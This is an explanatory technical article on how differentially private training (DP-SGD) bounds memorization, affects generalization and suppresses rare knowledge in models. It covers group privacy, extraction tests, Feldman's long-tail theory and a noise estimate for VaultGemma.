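# What differentially private training does to memorization, generalization and rare knowledge

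## What private training guarantees and what memorization means

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any single record in its data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistics drawn from confidential databases, and the US Census Bureau, Apple and Google later adopted it. In machine learning, the result is a trained model and the records are its training examples. A large language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text, and it can later reproduce some of that text exactly, including private details. Private training caps each record's influence and adds random noise, so that the finished model would probably have been much the same without any one record.

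Developers use differentially private training to protect the people whose data go into a model. The method limits how much the model can learn from any one record, so the model can also learn little from rare records. This limit applies to dangerous recipes and planted instructions as well as home addresses.

### The definition

Call two datasets neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. A training procedure A makes random choices, so the same data can lead to different models. In the standard form, which Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, set out for practitioners, A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

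Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability that training produces a model in S to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a very small δ. S can be any set of models, such as all those that complete a certain sentence or answer a certain question correctly. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller numbers mean stronger privacy. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the model does not depend on its data and is useless. At ε = ∞, there is no guarantee. Analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple database queries. Ponomareva and colleagues report that values up to 10 are common in deep learning.

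A survey method from 1965 shows how randomness protects individuals. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* applies it to a question about illegal drug use. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully; on tails they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. A drug user then says yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is three, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. One person's yes proves little, but across a thousand answers the randomness largely averages out, and the surveyor can estimate the true share of users.

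Membership inference is the task of determining whether a model's training data included a particular record. In the worst case, the attacker already knows every other record. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies the attacker's odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition, which is at most e^ε if δ is ignored. For ε = 2 that factor is about 7.4, so an attacker who starts at even odds can reach at most 88% certainty, and one who starts at 10% can reach 45%. Bernau, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning*, prove the general limit for an attacker who starts at even odds, 1/(1 + e^−ε). The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 5, as Ted points out, a suspicion of 10% can rise to 94%.

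These ceilings describe the most revealing model that training could produce, and a typical model reveals less. Bernau and colleagues also derive how often the same attacker guesses right on average when the protection is Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. With ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, their formula gives roughly 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Because of δ, the ceiling can occasionally fail. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that trades a slightly larger ε for an explicit failure probability. With the numbers above, an attacker who starts at even odds ends up at most 89% confident, except with a probability of about one in a billion. In the paper's simulations with Gaussian noise, failures were several orders of magnitude rarer than the theoretical limit. The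 paper also notes that a guarantee with δ of 1 or more is empty, since no probability exceeds 1.

Nothing anyone does with the model later can weaken the guarantee, provided they do not go back to the original data. The doctoral thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* calls this property post-processing. The guarantee therefore covers every future prompt, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

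### One step of private training

The standard algorithm is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. At each training step, the computer calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error would change with each of its parameters, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the error. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) presents the version that most later work builds on.

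1. Draw a random batch. Each record enters it independently with a fixed probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every record in the batch.
3. Clip: if a record's gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, scale it down to length C. Leave shorter ones alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
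6. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters a small distance against the result.

Clipping sets a limit in advance on how much one record can contribute, and the noise is scaled to that limit. Ordinary training often clips too, but usually after averaging the batch, which doesn't limit what an individual record contributes. Abadi and colleagues add noise during training rather than once to the finished model because, they argue, nobody has a tight description of how the final parameters depend on each record, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

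The effects of private training on rare knowledge all depend on the arithmetic of steps 4 and 5. Suppose m records in a batch have gradients that point in the same direction, each with the full length C. Together they shift the sum by mC, while the noise along that direction has a typical size of σC. With σ = 4, the shift from one record is a quarter of the typical noise, and the combined shift from a hundred such records is 25 times the noise.

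Every step uses up some of the privacy budget. Under the simplest rule, budgets add. If two procedures with independent randomness each allow a factor of e^ε, the pair allows e^2ε, because their probabilities multiply. Over thousands of steps this rule greatly overestimates the leakage, because a record is absent from most batches and the noise is unlikely to come out in the most revealing way at every step. Abadi and colleagues developed an accounting method that tracks the distribution of the privacy loss over the whole run, under which ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. For a run of 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. A published ε is therefore a proven upper bound on the leakage, and a better proof can lower it without any change to the model.

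The privacy guarantee also depends on the program doing what the proof assumes. Abadi and colleagues' analysis assumes that records enter batches independently, but they acknowledge that in practice programmers shuffle the data and cut it into batches for efficiency.

### What counts as one record

The definition protects "one record", and the developer decides what that is. A record is one training example under example-level privacy, or everything one person contributed under user-level privacy. User-level privacy requires the algorithm to limit the combined effect of each person's data.

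*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, uses a collection of emails to illustrate the difference between example-level and user-level privacy. Example-level privacy treats each email as a separate unit, while user-level privacy, in its simplest version, treats all the emails from one sender as a single unit. If someone mentions a diagnosis in forty emails, example-level privacy limits what the model learns from each email, but the model can still learn the diagnosis from all forty together. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) warns more generally that a person's examples tend to share features, so protecting them one at a time may not protect the person. *How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends user-level or larger units wherever possible, although very large units make privacy much harder to achieve.

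Ponomareva and colleagues say that choosing the unit of privacy for text is hard, because web text rarely comes with a reliable record of who wrote what, and a secret can appear in messages by several people. Developers of language models often settle for a block of fixed length. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, using a sequence of 1,024 tokens as the unit. A sequence may hold several short documents, and a long document may be split across several sequences, each with its own guarantee.

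The value of ε depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Some papers let them differ by the addition or removal of one record, and others by the replacement of one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an ε proved under the first definition can be up to twice as large under the second.

### Several copies of the same text

What happens when a text appears in more than one record? The definition answers this by repetition. Let D₀ be a dataset without the text, and D₁, D₂ and so on the same data with one copy, two copies and so on, each in its own record. Write Pⱼ for the probability of some outcome after training on Dⱼ. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so

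P₁ ≤ e^ε P₀ + δ

P₂ ≤ e^ε P₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) P₀ + δ(1 + e^ε)

and after k copies

Pₖ ≤ e^(kε) P₀ + δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

This weaker guarantee for several records together is called group privacy. The exponent grows linearly with the number of copies, so the factor grows exponentially, and the accumulated δ grows almost as fast.

VaultGemma, trained with ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, is a useful example because its training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and its guarantee counts each repeat of a sequence as a separate unit. The last column below gives the highest chance the bound permits for an outcome that would have a one-in-ten-billion chance if the text were left out of training, such as the model producing one particular random ten-digit number.

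| Copies | kε | Factor e^(kε) | Accumulated δ | Ceiling for a 1-in-10-billion outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 21 million |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 0.00002 | 1 in 7,100 |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 0.008 | 1 in 18 |
| 12 | 24 | 26 billion | 0.46 | no limit |
| 13 | 26 | 196 billion | 3.4 | no limit |

At thirteen copies, the accumulated δ passes 1 and the bound no longer limits the probability of any outcome. A common simpler formula for the accumulated δ, k·e^(kε)·δ, is slightly looser and passes 1 at eleven copies. The guarantee against membership inference weakens much sooner. The upper limit for an attacker who starts at even odds is 88% with one copy, 98% with two and 99.9999% with seven.

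This calculation works for any private procedure and ignores how DP-SGD handles copies. Computing the guarantee directly for groups can give a tighter bound. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) starts from the number of copies that land in the same batch. If each record has a 1% chance of entering a batch, two or more of seven copies land in the same batch in only about 0.2% of steps. In all other steps, the noise has to mask at most one copy. In Ganesh's test case, a run of 2,000 steps with δ fixed at 10⁻⁶, the directly computed ε grew nearly in proportion to the number of copies even when it was as high as 50. Under the general conversion, ε grew exponentially, and with σ = 1 a widely used software library returned ε = ∞ for groups of nine or more. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt,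 Stoian and colleagues, 2024) and *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024) also improve on the general bound by analysing the sampling directly.

Ganesh treats k times the single-record ε as the lowest possible true ε for a group of k records at the same δ. If that limit also holds for VaultGemma's settings, seven copies of a record still mean an ε of at least 14, even with better accounting that stops δ from exploding.

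None of this is evidence that a model has memorized repeated text. A vacuous upper bound doesn't rule memorization out either, so the only way to find out is to measure it.

### What researchers mean by memorization

Researchers define memorization in several ways that do not always agree. The most common definition is based on extraction. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, in which the model receives the first 50 tokens of a training passage and generates the next 50 by choosing the most likely token each time. The passage is extractable if those 50 tokens match the original.

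Requiring an exact match is a strict test of memorization. Cooper and colleagues give an example using a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, an older open model from Meta. The model's likeliest continuation matches the passage except for an ellipsis where the book has a full stop, so it fails the verbatim test. But when the model samples words according to their probabilities, it produces the exact text about 14% of the time. Three continuations within two characters of the original have a combined probability of about 36%. Near-verbatim tests therefore accept small differences. Sinha and colleagues count a text as approximately memorized if the continuation is within an edit distance of 10%. Other tests report the probability itself instead of a yes-or-no answer, which distinguishes a passage that should appear in about two attempts from one that would take about 500.

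Counterfactual memorization is how much better a model does on an example because that example was in its training data. Researchers measure it by training many models, some with the example and some without, and comparing the two groups' average performance on it. A famous quotation may be fully extractable yet have a counterfactual score near zero, because hundreds of other pages contain it and removing one has almost no effect. An odd photograph with an unusual label can have a high score even though there is no text to extract.

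Differential privacy directly limits counterfactual memorization, because its definition compares training with and without one record. The limit is tight for arbitrary strings but loose for text the model could partly predict without the record. At ε = 2, a completion with a chance of one in a billion without the record can rise only to about seven in a billion, but one with a 12% chance can rise to 88%. Differential privacy limits extraction only relative to what the model could do without the record, so text it could already complete stays just as extractable under any privacy budget.

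### Completing a text that was never in the data

Such texts are common. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so in 151,598 cases. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those 50-token sequences from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

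Near-duplicates and predictable text explain most of these completions. The team searched the original data for a random handful of the sequences and found near-duplicates of every one, with small differences that had let them past the filter. When the team deleted anything sharing even five consecutive tokens with a target, the share of targets still completed fell to about 1%, and those were largely predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model composing a distinctive passage on its own. The test was also lenient, because it used 25-token continuations, many of which are easy to guess. According to Cooper and colleagues, the field usually requires at least 50 tokens as evidence of extraction. *Train Once, Answer All (2025)*, which repeated the design on the open model OLMo-2-1B, reports that software licences and other boilerplate were especially common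 among the texts the model could complete.

Liu and colleagues then produced the effect on purpose. They took recent texts that the models could not have seen, including a news article and a blog post, and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one variant, random tokens replaced about half of the original tokens, so no version contained a long stretch of the text. After brief further training on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters completed the target text word for word. Training on short chunks of the text padded with random tokens mostly failed to produce the effect.

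The number of exact copies of a text is only a lower bound on how many records support it in private training. Near-duplicates, quotations and damaged copies are in separate records, and private training allows each record a small influence. Deduplication reduces the number of supporting records only by removing the copies that the filter recognizes.

Knowing a fact is different from being able to reproduce text that states it. A model might recite the opening of an encyclopedia entry about a chemist but fail a reworded question about where the chemist was born, or it could answer the question correctly without being able to reproduce any sentence from the entry. The test for whether a model knows a fact is therefore a question in new words. The relevant number is the fact's support count, which is the number of separate training records that state the fact in any wording.

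The privacy guarantee covers facts as well as exact text, because "models that answer this question correctly" is also a set of outcomes. A fact stated in only one record (a support count of one) gets the full protection of a single record. At ε = 2, a phone number found in one record stays practically out of reach, but a fact that the model would guess correctly 10% of the time without the record could be answered correctly up to 74% of the time with it. If hundreds of records state a fact in different words, the general group bound imposes no limit on how well the model can learn it. An extraction test might still find nothing, since no single wording occurs often enough for the model to repeat it.

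## What theory says about generalization and rare examples

A private model barely depends on any one record, so it cannot do much better on its training examples than on new examples from the same source. A large gap between the two usually means that a model has learned accidents of the sample, and private training limits this. But some details that look like accidents are real knowledge that appears only once in the training data, and a private model cannot learn much of that either.

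### How privacy limits the generalization gap

The generalization gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data from the same source. An algorithm is stable if changing one training example barely changes its output. The survey *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) states that "stable algorithms cannot overfit". Differential privacy is a strong form of stability.

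The proof for averages takes a few lines. Start with training examples drawn independently from one source, plus one fresh example from the same source. Swap a random training example for the fresh one and train again. Both examples come from the same source, so the retrained model is as accurate on the fresh example, on average, as the original model is on its training data. But the two training sets differ in only one record, so the retrained model must also behave much like the original, which never saw the fresh example. On average, then,

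training accuracy ≤ e^ε × test accuracy + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget for replacing one record. With ε = 0.1 and a test accuracy of 60%, training accuracy can be at most about 66%. With ε = 2, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it doesn't rule out any training accuracy.

Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, prove a better bound. They measure stability by how far one example can shift the probability of any outcome, a notion they take from work by Raef Bassily and colleagues, *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015). In their result, the average gap is at most

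(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

| ε (replacing one record) | Largest average gap, ignoring δ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 24 points |
| 1 | 46 points |
| 2 | 76 points |
| 4 | 96 points |
| 8 | 99.9 points |

Kulynych and colleagues also show that nobody can improve the step from privacy to stability using ε and δ alone. A budget of 2 for adding or removing a record can mean a budget of 4 for replacing one, which allows a gap of 96 points. The theorem therefore hardly limits the gap at the budgets common in deep learning. Researchers do measure small gaps in private models, but the stated ε does not guarantee them. These small gaps are less surprising because ε describes only the worst case.

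Theorems about a single training run need even smaller budgets. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that when δ = 0, the chance that training accuracy exceeds true accuracy by ε or more is at most 3e^(−ε²n), where n is the number of records. With 10,000 records and ε = 0.05, a gap of five points or more has a probability of at most about 4 in 100 billion. For δ above zero, the paper quotes a theorem by Kobbi Nissim and Uri Stemmer that limits the gap to 13ε with high probability. That bound is uninformative once ε reaches 1/13 (about 0.08), because the gap cannot exceed 1.

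Kulynych and colleagues' bound covers any score between 0 and 1, including robustness to corrupted images and accuracy on a subgroup. Applied directly, it is weak for very small groups, but they prove separately that accuracy on small groups carries over from training data to new data, on average. If a strongly private model does badly on a minority dialect in use, its developer should therefore be able to see the problem by measuring the model's accuracy on that dialect in the training data. A conventional model, by contrast, can fit every minority example it trained on and still fail on new ones.

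### The reusable holdout

The link between privacy and generalization first proved useful for a problem unrelated to personal data, overfitting to a holdout set. Developers usually set aside these examples to check a model's accuracy. The first check is valid, but if they adjust the model after seeing the result and check again, the model starts to depend on the holdout set and the reported accuracy drifts upward. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) proposed differential privacy as a remedy. If the accuracy results reveal almost nothing about any one holdout example, developers cannot overfit to the set.

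Their 2015 algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set.

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout computes it on both the training set and the holdout set.
3. If the two values differ by less than a slightly noisy threshold, it returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the two sets agree.
4. Otherwise it returns the holdout value with added noise and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

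Only the fourth step reveals much about the holdout set, so the number of valid checks can grow exponentially with the set's size, as long as the number of failed checks stays below roughly the square of that size.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on data with no pattern to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier that took a majority vote over up to 500 of them. No classifier can exceed 50% accuracy on such labels, but this one's measured accuracy on the ordinary holdout set was over 63%.

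A rough calculation reproduces that figure. Chance correlations in a set of this size are typically about 0.01, and the selected attributes average about 0.015. Five hundred votes of that strength add up to about 7.6, against a random spread of about 22, which is enough to get 63% of the holdout examples right. Each attribute contributes very little, and the error comes from the sum of hundreds of chance correlations that all point the same way in this sample.

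With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%. In another run, Dwork and colleagues gave 20 attributes a real correlation of 0.06 with the label, about six times the typical chance value. The analyst still found a good classifier, and the reported accuracy was valid. They used less noise than their proof requires, so the experiment demonstrates the method but isn't covered by its formal guarantee. Private training should likewise preserve patterns shared across thousands of records while its noise hides the quirks of a particular sample.

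### Why the most accurate model may need a gap

A small generalization gap shows only that a model performs about as well on new data as on its training data, and it may perform poorly on both. For example, a model that guesses at random has no generalization gap.

Vitaly Feldman, a computer scientist who co-wrote the holdout papers, went further and argued that the best possible model often needs a large gap between training and test accuracy. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) addresses why image classifiers fit 95–100% of their training data, including mislabelled pictures, even when they classify only 50–80% of new pictures correctly. Textbook theory treats such fitting as a fault. Feldman's explanation is that the data have a long tail of rare kinds of example, and a model can handle a rare kind only by memorizing the one example it has seen.

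The formal model divides the data into many subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. Each subpopulation has a single correct label. The learner knows neither the labels nor how common each subpopulation is, and it can only guess the label of a subpopulation it has never seen. The difficult cases are singletons, which are the only examples of their subpopulation in the training data. Some come from subpopulations that make up about 1/n of the data, where n is the number of training examples. Feldman calls these atypical, and memorizing one helps the learner label future examples from the same subpopulation. Others are outliers from subpopulations so rare that the learner will probably never see another example. The learner cannot tell which kind a singleton is.

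One of Feldman's examples works well with small numbers. Take 1,000 training examples and two equally likely labels. Half the data comes from 500 atypical subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in a thousand, and the other half from 500,000 outlier subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in a million. On average:

- 184 atypical subpopulations appear exactly once, 132 appear more than once, and 184 never appear.
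- About 500 outlier subpopulations appear, nearly all of them once.

The learner thus has about 684 singletons, made up of 184 atypical examples and 500 outliers. It gets 34% of new cases wrong if it memorizes every label, which is the lowest error rate possible with this data, and 43% wrong if it guesses on all the singletons. Nearly all of this nine-point difference comes from the atypical examples. The outliers account for only about 0.03 points, but the learner has to memorize them too because it cannot tell the two kinds apart.

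Feldman's main theorem covers any distribution of frequencies:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation,

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

In the small example, τ₁ is about 0.00027. Guessing on 684 singletons produces 342 errors, which gives the nine points again.

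For a more realistic case, Feldman takes 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. With 50,000 training examples and ten labels, about 17% of the examples are singletons, the only examples from their subpopulation. The best possible error on new data is about 15%, and guessing on singletons raises it to about 22%. The gap between training error and error on new data is a poor guide to quality here, because the worse learner has the smaller gap. The best learner gets every training example right, so its gap is about 15 points. The learner that guesses gets about 15% of its training examples wrong, so its gap is only about 7 points.

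The result depends on how much of the data lies near a frequency of 1/n. Feldman proves that if the data contain common subpopulations and extremely rare ones with nothing in between, ignoring singletons barely increases error. Memorizing an example helps only when it is a reasonable sign that more like it will follow.

### The cost of privacy in Feldman's model

Feldman measures how much a model memorizes an example's label by comparing training with and without that example, a quantity called counterfactual memorization. Its average over the training set equals the expected generalization gap, up to a difference usually smaller than 1/n. Limiting the gap therefore amounts to limiting average memorization, and the theorem quantifies the resulting increase in error.

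For a singleton, privacy limits the chance of a correct answer to

e^ε × (probability of the likeliest label, given all the other data) + δ

The limit holds even under a weak kind of privacy that protects only the labels. With ten equally likely labels, the ceiling is 27% at ε = 1 and reaches 100% at about ε = 2.3. With more possible labels, the bound applies up to a larger ε. For a million equally likely labels, the ceiling at ε = 8 is only 0.3%.

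Feldman uses group privacy to extend the result to subpopulations with a few examples, so the theorem gives firm limits for singletons but only weak ones for subpopulations with more than a handful of examples.

The same privacy budget can reduce accuracy more for one group than for another. Feldman compares two populations, each with 5,000 subpopulations and ten labels, and limits memorization to one half, which has the same effect here as ε ≈ 1.8. The population with 50,000 training examples loses at least 1.5 points of accuracy, and the one with 10,000 loses at least 3.5. If both are in one dataset of 60,000 examples, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy for the same protection. A group with more internal variety also loses more than a less varied group of the same size. A later section covers the losses measured in real groups.

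### Evidence for the long-tail theory

In 2020 Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory on standard image datasets in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. According to Feldman's summary, they estimated memorization scores with a method that avoids retraining a model for every example. The highly memorized images were a mix of outliers, mislabelled images and correctly labelled but unusual ones. Removing them from the training data significantly lowered accuracy on new images. They also looked for pairs in which removing one memorized training image made the model fail on one particular test image but few others. They found many in MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the two images usually looked alike. The theory predicts such pairs, because the training image is the only example the model has of its kind.

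*SoK* (2023), a review of memorization research, notes that models are likely to memorize everything in the tail, but only some of it affects any test example. This fits the theory, because a learner has to memorize the outliers in order to memorize the atypical cases.

One objection comes from experiments by Devansh Arpit and colleagues in 2017. They found that some forms of regularization, which discourage a network from fitting its data too closely, made networks worse at fitting random labels without much loss of accuracy on real ones. They concluded that learning doesn't require memorization. Feldman replies that almost all of those networks still fitted their real training labels nearly perfectly while reaching at most 78% test accuracy, so they were still memorizing. Only two of the techniques held training accuracy down to about 97%, and with those two, test accuracy fell as the ability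 to fit random labels fell. This answers the objection, but results from two techniques are weak evidence that learning does require memorization.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) claims to be the first empirical test of the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts the language results as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorization also helps because a model can combine memorized rare features to handle cases it has never seen. If so, Feldman's analysis, in which each memorized example helps only its own subpopulation, would understate the harm from forgetting.

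Gavin Brown, Mark Bun, Feldman, Adam Smith and Kunal Talwar proved a stronger result in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2021). Feldman's original theorem concerns only labels, so a model could satisfy it by remembering that an odd picture is labeled "plane" and little else about the picture. Brown and colleagues show that for some natural kinds of data, a nearly optimal model has to retain information about entire training examples. This kind of memorization is closer to what language models do when they reproduce text, and it is worse for privacy. But the proof covers particular constructed problems, and according to the 2025 survey, it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets.

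### How well the theory fits language models

Feldman assumes that the learner cannot work out an unseen subpopulation's label from the rest of the data. This assumption fits arbitrary facts well, such as a minor chemist's date of birth, but fits grammar, arithmetic and common sense poorly, because thousands of other records help with each new case. A private language model could therefore keep most of its general ability and still lose isolated facts.

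The theorem also weights errors by how often each subpopulation appears in new data from the same source, but people rarely evaluate language models that way. Exam-style benchmarks mostly cover well-documented subjects, so a model could lose much of its rare knowledge and still score well. A benchmark of obscure facts would exaggerate the loss.

Text also doesn't fit Feldman's model neatly. A prompt usually has many acceptable continuations, while each subpopulation in the main theorem has one correct label. Web pages contain text copied from other pages, so the examples are not independent. A language model trained on most of its text only once or a few times gets many singletons wrong even without privacy. The theorem compares a private model with the best possible learner. An ordinary language model may also fall well short of that learner, in which case part of the loss the theorem predicts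 would occur without privacy noise.

### How clipping and noise suppress rare patterns

Feldman's theorem applies to any private algorithm but does not describe what happens during training. Two analyses from 2026 follow DP-SGD step by step in networks small enough to study mathematically. Both use a network with one layer of adjustable units and artificial inputs made of two patches each.

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents each example as two patches. One holds a signal that every member of the class shares, like the basic shape of a 3. The other holds random variation whose statistical structure depends on the class, like the odd ways people write a 3. The paper calls the second patch noise, but it carries information about the class, and a network can use it when the shared signal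 is weak. Calling it a "class-specific pattern" avoids confusion with the noise added for privacy.

Zhang and colleagues track how closely a unit's weights line up with the pattern in a training example. In ordinary training this alignment grows at each step, and it grows fastest on examples the network still gets wrong. Clipping multiplies the growth by roughly

C / (strength of the signal + size of the class-specific pattern)

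More varied classes have longer gradients, so clipping removes more of each gradient. The privacy noise then pushes the weights in random directions and can undo alignment they have already gained. The noise also keeps the guaranteed bound on training loss from shrinking towards zero, however long training lasts.

The shared signal goes through the same clipping and noise, but in the error bounds its strength grows in proportion to the number of examples in the class, because they all push the model in the same direction. The strength of the class-specific pattern grows only with the square root of that number. With 100 examples, the shared signal is strengthened by a factor of 100 and the pattern by a factor of 10. Privacy noise also penalizes the pattern more, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input dimensions.

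Zhang and colleagues conclude from these bounds that private training harms long-tailed examples more than others. The bounds don't strictly prove this, because they are upper limits on the error, and a higher limit does not imply a higher error. The paper also defines long-tailed examples as those whose patterns align well with the weights of a network trained without privacy, which selects cases where ordinary memorization works.

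Their experiments mostly support what the proof leaves unproven. The team trained networks on 500 artificial examples from five classes, both without privacy and with differential privacy at ε = 8. Without privacy, the networks learned the signal and the class-specific pattern about equally well. With privacy, alignment with the pattern fell far below alignment with the signal and became negative. Non-private networks could classify examples with almost no shared signal if the patterns were distinctive enough, while private networks did badly on such examples however distinctive the patterns were. Private networks came close to the best possible accuracy when the signal was strong.

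On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ordinary networks were about equally accurate on usual and unusual images, while private networks were clearly worse on the unusual ones. The team identified unusual images by how much each one added to the statistical spread of its class in the test set. This measures how odd an image is, not whether a network memorized it, so the experiment supports the prediction about accuracy but does not directly test the mechanism.

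Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, give each class a common feature and a rare one, and treat everything else in the image as meaningless. Their central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio, which is the strength of a feature divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise. They prove a lower limit on the expected loss as well as an upper one, so their case does not rest on upper limits alone. The privacy term in the lower limit is proportional to

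1 / (share of the data × feature-to-noise ratio²)

The privacy term doubles when a group's share of the examples is halved, and quadruples when its feature is half as strong. In the paper's artificial data, the best-placed group makes up 44% of the examples and has a feature strength of 4, while the worst-placed group makes up 11% and has a strength of 0.5. By this formula, the privacy term is 256 times larger for the worst-placed group. This does not predict the ratio of the losses, because the formula leaves out constants and another term in the lower limit can cancel the privacy term when the dataset is small.

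In the experiment on these data, loss generally rose as noise increased, and the differences between groups widened. Xu and Chen also find that loss can rise gradually while accuracy holds steady and then drops sharply. Accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the right answer first, so it doesn't fall until the noise is strong enough to change which answer ranks first.

Their tests on real images are weaker evidence. They padded each picture and shrank it so that the object filled less of the image, then trained privately at ε = 3. As the padding increased from 0% to 75%, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10. The table has no comparison with ordinary training, which would probably also do worse on smaller objects. Their observation that private networks misclassify mostly badly written digits is weak for the same reason, since ordinary networks probably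 do too.

### Can privacy noise improve generalization?

Some theory suggests that private training can instead improve generalization. A 2025 paper by Shi and colleagues analyses private gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step, in a similar two-layer network. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper shows that the private version can generalize better than ordinary gradient descent if the signal in the data is not too weak compared with the noise. Xu and Chen say that this result applies to inputs with very many dimensions, while their own covers inputs with a moderate number.

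The disagreement depends largely on what there is to memorize. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier analyses, including that of Shi and colleagues, mostly assume that the second patch is Gaussian noise with no information about the class. Memorizing such noise can only interfere with learning, so a method that discourages memorization may help. When the patch does carry information, as in Zhang and colleagues' model, the same method removes something useful. Real datasets contain both kinds of variation, and, as Feldman's singletons show, a learning algorithm often can't distinguish them. Private training might therefore improve accuracy on data with many errors and few meaningful rare examples, and reduce it where rare examples matter.

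### A signal-to-noise estimate for a large language model

Neither small-network analysis gives the number of records a large language model would need to learn something. The settings published for VaultGemma allow a rough estimate. Training took 100,000 steps, with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier σ of 0.614. The estimate assumes that the data consisted of 13 trillion tokens in sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences.

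Each sequence then has about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering any given batch, and it enters about 4.08 batches over the whole run. Clipping limits its gradient to length C each time, so even if the gradient always points in the same direction, one sequence can push the model at most about 4C in that direction.

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.614C per step in any direction. Independent noise partly cancels, so its total grows with the square root of the number of steps. Over 100,000 steps, it accumulates to about 316 × 0.614C, or 194C. One sequence's contribution is about 2% as large, so matching the noise takes about 48 sequences with contributions in the same direction.

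| Aligned sequences | Largest total push | Push compared with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4C | 0.02 |
| 10 | 41C | 0.2 |
| 48 | 196C | 1.0 |
| 100 | 408C | 2.1 |
| 500 | 2,040C | 10.5 |

In general, the number of aligned records needed to match the noise is

σ × (number of records) / (batch size × √steps)

With a dataset half as large and the same training settings, 24 records would be enough, because each would appear in twice as many batches. The privacy guarantee would be weaker for the same reason.

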